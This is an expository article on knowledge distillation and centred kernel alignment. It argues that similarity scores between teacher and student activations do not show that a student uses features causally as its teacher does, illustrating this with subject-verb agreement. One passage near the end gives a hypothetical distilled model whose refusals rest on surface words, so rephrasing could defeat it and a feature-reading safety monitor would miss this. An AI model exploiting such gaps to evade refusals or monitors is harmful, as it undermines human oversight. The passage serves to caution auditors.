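# Representation similarity and the causal use of features in distilled models

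## What would it mean for a student to use a feature as its teacher does?

In knowledge distillation, engineers train a neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, that already does a task well. The student is usually smaller, so it takes less computation to run, and it often performs nearly as well. Basic distillation compares only the two networks' outputs, so it leaves open whether the student computes them the same way as the teacher. To find out, researchers often record the internal activity of both networks on the same inputs and compute a score for how similar the recordings are. Whether a high score shows that the student solves the task the same way as the teacher depends on what "the same way" means, and the phrase can mean several different things.

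### Distillation and its loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard recipe. A classifier or language model ends in a list of raw scores, the logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in ordinary use, and raising it flattens the distribution. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002 at $T=1$, but 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at $T=4$. The student learns from these softened outputs because the small probabilities carry information that the correct answer alone lacks. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

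Training then drives down a loss, a number that measures how far the student's softened probabilities $q_i$ lie from the teacher's $p_i$. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, write it as a Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the training inputs $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the student gives low probability to an answer that the teacher gives high probability. The 2015 paper uses the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, instead. The two differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they have the same gradient with respect to the student's weights. Where the correct answers are available, Hinton and colleagues add an ordinary loss on those answers, usually with a much lower weight, and multiply the softened loss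 by $T^2$ because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$.

This loss depends on the networks only through their outputs, so any arrangement of the student's inner layers that produces the right logits minimizes it. The gradient for each student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At high temperatures, with the logits centred on zero, minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two networks' logits.

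Softened outputs can still teach a student a surprising amount. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a student on handwritten digits with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single offset in its output layer, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The experiment measured only outputs, so it doesn't show that a student which generalizes like its teacher also computes like its teacher. Even the outputs often fail to match. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found surprisingly large gaps between the output distributions of teachers and students, even when the student had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly. They attributed the gaps mainly to the difficulty of the optimization.

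Some variants of distillation constrain the student's internal representations. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) divides them into methods that match selected intermediate layers directly and methods that match how examples are positioned relative to one another, which suit teachers and students with very different architectures.

### Features, and a student with the wrong rule

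A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. If we feed the network a thousand sentences and record one layer's activations, we get a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each neuron. This table is the layer's representation of those sentences. A feature is a property of the input that the network may encode in its activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A feature seldom has its own column. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers generally think of such concepts as spread over many neurons, and the groups of neurons that carry different concepts overlap.

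Grammatical number is a convenient example because two simple rules for it are easy to confuse. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a sentence from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the verb agrees with "keys". *Under the Hood* (2018) explains that to get this right, a language model has to detect the subject's number, store it while processing other words, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. A simpler rule is to make the verb agree with the most recent noun, which here is "cabinet" and gives "is".

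Suppose a teacher makes the verb agree with the subject, while its student makes it agree with the nearest noun. The difference would not show in most sentences, because the two rules can give different verbs only when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, stands between the subject and the verb. Linzen (2018) reports in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a Wikipedia corpus have no attractor.

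An average score can therefore hide the rule almost completely. Linzen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the number of a verb from the words before it, and trained another that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order. Their overall error rates differed by only a few percentage points, at 0.83% for the full network and 4.2% for the nouns-only network. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network erred on roughly 6% of cases and the nouns-only network on 46.4%.

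A student that uses only the nearest noun is an idealization, but not a far-fetched one. People make similar errors, and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes experiments in which speakers, prompted with "the key to the cabinets", often continued with "are". According to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), GPT-2, a language model from 2019, prefers the correct verb more strongly when the noun between the subject and verb shares the subject's number. This shows that the intervening noun influences GPT-2, but not that GPT-2 follows it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) interprets the unevenness of models' agreement errors as a hint that specific patterns or surface heuristics, rather than a general rule, may drive the predictions.

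### Four ways to match

The least demanding way for a student to match its teacher is to give the same outputs on the tested inputs. A developer who says that a student keeps its teacher's accuracy is claiming this kind of match. The nearest-noun student passes any test set without attractors. Adding attractors would expose it, but the tester has to suspect the nearest-noun rule first, and for most behaviours of a large model nobody has a clear list of rival rules. A better average score doesn't guarantee a better rule either. Linzen cites a comparison in which one language model predicted the average word better than another but made three times as many agreement errors on sentences with four attractors.

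Claims that a student "has similar representations" are about the geometry of activations, meaning whether the two networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for this, running from 0 to 1. The choice of inputs matters here too. If no sentence in the comparison contains an attractor, the subject and the nearest noun always have the same number, so the sentences fall into the same two groups whether a network encodes the subject's number or the nearest noun's. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in vision, where shape and texture go together so reliably in natural photographs that a comparison can overstate the similarity between a system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture.

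A third kind of claim is that the student "encodes" or "still represents" the feature. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. If probes succeed on both networks, the feature is decodable from both. But a probe is not part of the network, so its success does not show that any later part of the network uses the same information. The nearest-noun student may well carry the number of "keys" in its activations, since the word is in the input, while the part that picks the verb uses the number of "cabinet". Haskins and Adams use probes to study where information becomes accessible, and a separate causal test, putting activations from one run into another, to study which components produce the behaviour.

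The claim that a student *uses* a feature as its teacher does is about what would happen if the feature had a different value inside the network while everything else stayed the same. Geiger and colleagues formally define such an intervention as replacing the mechanism that computes a variable with a constant and leaving all other mechanisms alone. Let $y_t(x; N \leftarrow n)$ be the teacher's output on input $x$ when an experimenter sets the internal value of feature $N$ to $n$, and let $y_s(x; N \leftarrow n)$ be the student's. The student uses $N$ as the teacher does if changing the value of $N$ changes $y_s$ in the same way as it changes $y_t$, over the whole range of inputs and values that the claim is meant to cover. In practice, experimenters usually set the value with an interchange intervention, which copies in activations from another input.

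A teacher and a student might both continue "the keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, with "are". If only the subject's number is changed to singular inside each network, the teacher switches to "is" but the student does not. If only the nearest noun's number is changed instead, the student switches but the teacher does not. Before these interventions, the two networks could have chosen the same verb for every test sentence and grouped the sentences identically, and a probe could have recovered the subject's number equally well from both. Even together, these matches would not mean that the student uses the subject's number as the teacher does.

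A low similarity score also doesn't prove that the student uses the feature differently from its teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that systems can produce matching outputs from different representations. A student could likewise respond correctly to changes in the subject's grammatical number even if its activations are arranged quite differently from the teacher's.

### Causal organization

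Causal use is an effect, and causal organization refers here to the mechanism that produces it. The term covers three things: which internal states carry the feature, which later components read those states, and how the output changes when the states change. In the agreement example, the number of "keys" might be carried by the activations at the word "keys" in an early layer. A later component copies it to the position where the verb will come, which raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". Two networks may have the same carrier but different readers, as with the student that encodes the subject's number but does not use it. They may also share both carriers and readers but differ in the response, for instance if a change of number flips the verb in one network and barely shifts the probabilities in the other.

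A feature's effect may depend on a single component or on several that can compensate for one another. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 with its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, on continuing a sequence of numerals. In both networks they identified an attention head (a component that moves information between word positions) that attends from the end of the text to the last numeral and helps produce the next one. Knocking out this head cut the margin for the correct answer over a wrong one by about 35% in the teacher and about 78% in the student. The head does much the same job in both networks, but the student has less backup when it is removed. Someone who cares only about how the output responds to the numeral may call this the same use, but the networks are organized differently, which matters for predicting what happens when a component fails.

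Position in the network matters less. DistilGPT-2 has six layers and GPT-2 has twelve, so the student cannot copy the teacher's layout. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that a head in layer 4 of the student closely reproduces the attention pattern of a layer-9 head that GPT-2 uses to compare years in prompts where the second year must be later than the first. This similarity is good evidence that the two heads attend to the same positions, but showing that they do the same thing with the information there requires intervening on both.

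The comparison therefore has to be between the roles features play, not their locations in each network. Geiger and colleagues make this workable by proposing that a short algorithm people can follow may be a faithful simplification of a network's millions of low-level details. If "find the subject, take its number, choose the verb accordingly" faithfully simplifies both networks, including how they respond to interventions, then they share a causal organization at that level of description, even if one spreads the middle step over four layers and the other does it in one. Claims that a student "has the same mechanism" or "keeps the circuit" are claims about this shared organization, and they require more than a matching response at the output.

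### What depends on it

The difference matters most when people want to reuse their work on the teacher. Suppose an auditor finds that a teacher model refuses dangerous requests because of an internal feature that marks them as dangerous, and shows that setting this feature is enough to switch refusal on or off. A student distilled from that model might refuse every dangerous prompt in the audit, but do so because of certain words that usually appear in such prompts, a shortcut like the nearest-noun rule. The auditor's prediction that rephrasing won't help an attacker would then be wrong for the student, even though it holds for the teacher. A monitor that reads the danger feature in the student would be tracking something that doesn't affect whether the student refuses.

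That case is hypothetical. Haskins and Adams provide the closest evidence. They conclude from several teacher and student pairs that similar performance is not a reliable sign of similar internal computation, and they warn of brittle mechanisms in high-stakes uses. Their tasks were simple, such as number sequences and short factual questions, and did not include safety audits. But the reasoning does not depend on the task. An explanation of the teacher is a set of predictions about what would change its output, and those predictions hold for the student only if the same changes have the same effects there. The auditor therefore has to repeat the intervention in the student, on inputs where the rival rules give different outputs, but does not have to find the feature in the same layer, or even in one place.

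## What does centred kernel alignment measure?

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of neural networks as a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The measure is older than the paper, and its simplest version is identical to the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

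### From activations to a score

The calculation starts with a probe set, the $n$ inputs on which the researcher compares the two networks. The teacher layer's representation of these inputs is an $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$, and the student layer's is an $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$. Each row must represent the same input in both matrices, but the columns don't have to correspond or be equal in number.

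Centring means subtracting each column's mean, so that every activation becomes a departure from that neuron's average. The next step is to take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives a table of similarities between inputs called a Gram matrix:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}$$

Entry $K_{ij}$ is large when inputs $i$ and $j$ push the teacher's neurons away from their averages in the same direction, and negative when they push them in opposite directions. Both Gram matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the widths of the layers, so we can compare them entry by entry. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent, does this:

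$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

The matrix $H$ performs the centring. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already have mean zero, $H$ changes nothing, and the trace is just the sum of the products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA corrects for each layer's HSIC with itself. With $h_{KL}$ as shorthand for $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the two layers' HSIC with themselves, the score is

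$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}$$

*RL's Razor* (2025) equivalently writes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The kernel is the function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Linear CKA uses the dot product, which is the linear kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that can put more emphasis on small distances, but it gave similar results in most of their experiments, and linear CKA has become the usual choice.

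For centred data, linear CKA has an equivalent form that works with neurons instead of pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of $X^{\top}Y$ measures how one teacher neuron varies together with one student neuron, so the numerator adds up the squared covariation over all pairs of neurons.

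A case with four inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Take the phrases "the key to the cabinet", "the key to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets", in that order. Suppose the teacher layer has one neuron for the number of the subject and another for the number of the nearest noun, each with activation 1 for singular and 3 for plural. The student layer has a single neuron, for the subject's number, with the same two values. Every neuron averages 2, so centring turns the values into $-1$ and $1$:

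$$X = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -1\\ -1\\ 1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Gram matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\ 0&2&-2&0\\ 0&-2&2&0\\ -2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&1&1\\ -1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries of $K$ sum to 32 and those of $L$ to 16, so CKA is $16/(\sqrt{32}\times 4)$, or about 0.71. The other form gives the same value, because $X^{\top}Y$ has the entries 4 and 0, whose squares sum to 16, and the norms of $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are $\sqrt{32}$ and 4. Without centring, the result would have been 0.91, because the raw activations are all positive, which makes every pair of phrases look somewhat similar.

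If the student's only neuron encoded the nearest noun's number instead, the entries of $X^{\top}Y$ would be 0 and 4, and the score would again be 0.71. CKA adds up shared variation regardless of which feature it comes from.

### What the score ignores

Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of neurons), then $XQ(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Multiplying all activations by one positive constant also leaves CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels in the normalization. The invariance to rotation is useful for comparing separately trained networks, where neuron 12 in one need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. The size of the Gram matrix also doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so a researcher can compare a wide teacher with a narrow student without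 first matching up their neurons.

An invertible linear map $A$ that stretches some directions more than others can change the score, since $XAA^{\top}X^{\top}$ generally differs from $XX^{\top}$. The next layer of a network can undo such a map if its weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, so the score can fall while the network's function stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this because they thought the scale of different directions was informative. Networks trained from different starting weights tended to develop similar directions of greatest variance, and CKA gives those directions the most weight.

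Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. They give the example of word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". A rotation would destroy the meaning of that axis without affecting CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in response to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of neurons, one in each network, that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map, and they proved that this makes CCA useless for wide layers. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some weighted sum of its neurons can generally reproduce any pattern of values over those inputs. CCA then gives every such layer the same score, whether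 or not it has anything in common with the layer it is compared with. CKA still works in this case, although its ordinary estimator has a different problem there.

To test the measures, they trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights. Each layer in one copy should be most similar to the same layer in another copy. Choosing the layer with the highest linear CKA gave the right match 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for variants of CCA. Linear CKA had no such advantage on Transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. It found the match in 73.6% to 95.6% of cases, and the CCA score based on squared correlations did so in 87.8% to 95.3%, depending on where within each sublayer they recorded the activations. CCA becomes unreliable when there are too few examples relative to the number of neurons, but the Transformer experiment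 used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons.

Papers often report two other measures alongside CKA. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities between inputs for each system, then correlates the two tables. It usually measures similarity with correlations rather than dot products. Procrustes distance is the distance left between two sets of activations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

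### Choices that move the score

A CKA value depends on the probe set as well as the two layers being compared. If we replace the four phrases in the worked example with two in which both nouns are singular and two in which both are plural, the teacher's two neurons always have the same value and $K$ becomes exactly twice $L$. The score then rises from 0.71 to 1, even though neither network has changed.

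A CKA score describes how similar two networks are on the kind of input used to compute it, and adding more inputs of that kind does not show how similar they are on other kinds. *Objectives Matter* (2023), a comparison of vision models, found no noticeable difference in a debiased form of CKA between about a thousand examples and a million, so a thousand inputs may be enough to estimate the score for a given kind of input. Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed CKA between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on 1,000 texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, but their causal tests, including the year comparisons, used prompts written to a template. The two networks could be more or less alike on those prompts than on the stories.

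Language models also produce a separate row of activations for every token, so the researcher has to decide what counts as one input. Faumi and Sumanathilaka averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text. Kornblith and colleagues gave each token its own row. Another option is to keep only the token whose activations feed the final classifier. Averaging is risky for subject-verb agreement, because whether the subject is singular or plural matters most at the position just before the verb, and the average mixes that position with up to 255 others.

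Layer pairing, the choice of which student layer to compare with which teacher layer, can matter even more. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tried two rules. Matching by layer number paired the student's last layer with teacher layer 5 (counting from 0), and CKA was 0.314. CKA rose to 0.790 when they matched by relative depth, which paired the student's last layer with the teacher's last layer, layer 11. Matching by relative depth is reasonable here, since the student started training with copies of every other teacher layer.

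They also report averages of 0.752 for pairing layers by number and 0.921 for pairing them by relative depth, but these are harder to compare because the first covers three pairs of layers and the second covers six. Their description of the relative-depth rule is also inconsistent. The formula pairs student layers 3 and 4 with teacher layers 6 and 8, but their list pairs them with 7 and 9.

Some researchers avoid choosing a rule for matching layers by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this inflates the result. Even between unrelated networks, some pairs score higher than others by chance, and the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs, which is 72 for a six-layer student and a twelve-layer teacher.

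### Few inputs and many dimensions

The HSIC formula above is a biased estimator. On a finite probe set, it tends to give values that are too high, and the CKA computed from it also tends to be too high. The excess can be very large when there are few inputs and many neurons.

The cause lies on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's similarity to itself. Suppose the activations in both layers are pure random noise with variance 1. A diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ squares and comes to about $p$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ products with random signs, which mostly cancel, and has a typical size of only $\sqrt{p}$. With enough neurons, both Gram matrices therefore look like a multiple of the identity matrix, and so they look like each other. The matching diagonals contribute about $np_1p_2$ to the numerator of CKA, while the squared norm of each Gram matrix is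 about $np^2 + n^2p$. Dividing one by the other gives, up to a minor correction, the approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\left(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\right)\left(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\right)}}$$

For two layers of equal width this simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 at points where both have 768 neurons. Two unrelated noise matrices of that width would score about 0.88 on 100 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.03 on 25,000. Real activations are not independent noise, so these figures show only how large the problem can become.

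Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the effect by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The biased score rose with the number of columns. They then compared the layers of an image classifier with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that the classifier's activations for one picture were paired with the brain's response to another. The biased score barely fell, even though the shuffling had destroyed any real correspondence.

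The remedy is to set the diagonal to zero and change the centring to allow for the missing entries. For $i \neq j$, the new entries are

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm}$$

with all sums taken after the diagonal has become zero. The debiased score is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and it can run from $-1$ to 1. In the example with four phrases it is 0.5 instead of 0.71. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments it stayed near zero for random and shuffled data, and rose above zero only for some brain regions with the rows in the right order. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used this estimator, so the noise level of 0.43 for 1,000 inputs does not apply to their scores.

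Debiased CKA is still biased, because the correction makes only the estimate of each HSIC term unbiased, and CKA is a ratio of these terms. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Recording only some of the neurons adds another bias, which *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyses. This bias is a serious concern for brain recordings, but much less so for a teacher and student, where an experimenter can record every neuron in a layer. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages the unbiased HSIC estimates over small batches of inputs, which saves memory and makes the result independent of the batch size.

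Shuffling is a useful check with any estimator. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons on 25,000 inputs, the debiased score for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct the score. They shuffle the rows many times, compute the score each time, and set the calibrated score to zero unless the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If they report the highest score among many layer pairs, they compare it with the highest score from each shuffle. Earlier work had found that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After this correction, most of that trend disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

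### What researchers have checked the scores against

Even a well-estimated score needs to be checked against an outside standard to show that it tracks meaningful differences between networks. The broadest attempt to provide such a standard is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs.

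Part of the benchmark compares similarity scores with the networks' predictions. For each dataset, Klabunde and his co-authors trained networks that differed only in their random seed and scored every pair with every measure. They then correlated the scores with the difference in the two networks' accuracy, the share of inputs on which they chose different answers, and the divergence between their output probabilities. For the language model BERT on film reviews, CKA's correlation was 0.48 with output divergence and $-0.06$ with the difference in accuracy, where a higher number means better agreement.

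No measure was consistently best. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which ran new measures on the same benchmark, also describes performance as "very task-dependent". The language ranking gives some reason to prefer CKA for comparing language models, but it does not help interpret a score of 0.9 for any particular pair.

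Accuracy, disagreement and output divergence all measure behaviour, and the nearest-noun student can match the teacher's behaviour on sentences without attractors. None of the three involves changing a feature inside a network, so none tests causal use.

The benchmark also has tests based on how the networks were trained, and one comes closer to the nearest-noun problem. Klabunde and his co-authors added artificial shortcuts to the training data, features that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. A good measure should find networks trained on the same version of the data more similar than networks trained on different versions. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier but 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where the best measures reached 0.64. So even the top-ranked measure for language did poorly here at distinguishing models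 trained to rely on different features.

The shortcut test manipulates the training data and checks the networks' performance, but does not intervene on their activations. Klabunde and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns. In these tests they compared only the last hidden layer of each network, whereas studies of distillation often report scores for layers throughout the teacher and student.

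## Can a student score high and still lack the feature?

A student can score close to 1 on CKA even if its activations contain no information about a feature that the teacher relies on. This can happen when the feature explains little of the variation in the teacher's activations, because CKA weights the largest sources of variation much more than proportionally.

### How variance sets the weights

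The weighting is easiest to see if we describe a layer by its principal components instead of its neurons. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most over the probe set, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The components are uncorrelated with one another, and switching to them is only a rotation, so CKA stays the same. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the teacher's $i$-th component, $\mu_j$ the variance of the student's $j$-th, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two. Their covariance is $r_{ij}\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}$, and putting this into the formula for CKA gives

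$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Kornblith and colleagues describe linear CKA as similar to CCA, but with components weighted by the variance they explain. A component that both networks share, with variance $\lambda$ in each, adds $\lambda^2$ to the numerator. A shared component with nine times the variance of another therefore adds 81 times as much.

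Suppose a teacher layer has only two components. One encodes the topic of the sentence and has variance 9, and the other encodes the number of the subject and has variance 1. A student that keeps the topic and drops the subject's number scores

$$\frac{9\times 9}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\times 9} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.994$$

If the student fills the second component with unrelated noise of the same variance, the score is $81/82$, or about 0.988.

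The general rule depends on the share of the squared variance that belongs to the missing component $k$:

$$g_k = \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the student matches the teacher on everything else, CKA is $\sqrt{1-g_k}$ when the student drops the component and $1-g_k$ when it replaces the component with noise. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the rule for noise in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* and show that it closely predicts the scores when they scramble one component of real brain recordings. The rule for a dropped component gives the score of 0.71 in the earlier example with four phrases, where the student dropped one of two components with equal variance, so $g_k$ was one half.

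Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine form of the Procrustes distance, and it weights components less steeply:

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_*\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_*}}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, whereas the Frobenius norm in CKA squares them before adding. The effect of a missing component therefore depends on its share of the variance, $f_k = \lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$, and the two scores become $\sqrt{1-f_k}$ and $1-f_k$. In the example, $f_k$ is 0.1, so the student that drops the subject's number scores 0.949. This is still high, so changing the measure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

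| What the student's layer contains | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Topic, and noise in place of the subject's number | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| Topic, and the nearest noun's number in place of the subject's | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Topic with variance 1, and the subject's number with variance 100 | 0.120 | 0.409 |

The third row shows the nearest-noun student on ordinary text. If the two nouns have the same number in 95% of sentences, and singulars and plurals are equally common, their numbers have a correlation of 0.9. The student then scores even higher than one with no second component.

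The student in the last row has every feature the teacher has, but at different scales. A later layer could undo this scaling, yet the student's CKA is 0.12. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero even when two networks represent exactly the same function.

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) show a related result in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They find that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree, on average, over a distribution of decoding tasks. This average can be high even if the readouts disagree completely on the one task that matters to an auditor.

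### Deleting components from trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how many components they could remove from a real layer before the score changed noticeably. They took the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they compared the reduced representation with the original. They also trained a probe to predict from the reduced representation whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

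CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components were removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached its threshold with about 85% removed, when accuracy was 70%, and a variant of CCA did so with about 55% removed, when accuracy was 75%. However, the CCA variant was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated layer 7 of one network as more similar to every other layer of that network than to layer 7 of a network trained from a different seed.

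*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and found an average threshold of 99% for CKA. The paper proposes a rival measure, which is a possible source of bias, but the result agrees with the one for BERT. Deleting components from the other end has the opposite effect. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed the leading component from synthetic data, CKA immediately changed by a large amount.

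Another experiment by Ding and colleagues is more favourable to CKA and resembles the nearest-noun problem. It used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but some had apparently learned to rely on shared words, a rule that fails on pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". On a test built to expose that rule, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

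Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on the ordinary sentences only. The CKA distance between each copy and the one that did best on the special test still had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the gap in accuracy on that test. The correlation was 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for the CCA variant. So activations on ordinary inputs contain some information about which rule a network follows, and CKA captures part of it. In a second set of models, the correlation for CKA was only 0.23 on a test with antonyms and 0.12 on one with numerical reasoning. Correlations of this size can reveal a tendency across a hundred models, but they are too weak to determine whether a particular student has its teacher's rule.

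### Near-perfect scores without the task information

Cloos and colleagues started with random noise instead of damaging a good representation. They adjusted the noise to get the highest possible similarity score with electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys. As the score rose, they repeatedly trained a classifier to predict a variable in the monkeys' task from the synthetic data.

In one of the experiments, monkeys watched coloured moving dots while a cue told them whether to judge the colour or the motion. A classifier could recover the cue from the recordings. It did less well on synthetic data optimized for CKA, even when the CKA score was close to 1.

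They also looked for the score at which the synthetic data contained 90% of the task information in the recordings. On a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six measures they had optimized. For an angular version of the Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 on one dataset but about 0.8 on another, although the two experiments used similar tasks. A fixed cut-off, such as treating any score above 0.9 as good, therefore has no general justification.

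The order in which the synthetic data acquired the principal components explains much of this. The component with the highest variance always came first. With Procrustes as the objective, lower-variance components followed at moderate scores, but with CKA they appeared only when the score was very high. When two components had about equal variance, the measures behaved alike. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variances, and the scores at which each component appeared hardly changed, so the result probably also applies to artificial networks with similarly uneven variances.

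However, the experiment used synthetic data rather than a distilled student. A student has to reproduce its teacher's outputs, which pushes it to keep whatever the task requires, at least on the training inputs. The experiment shows that a representation can have a high CKA and still lack task information, but not how often distillation produces such a student.

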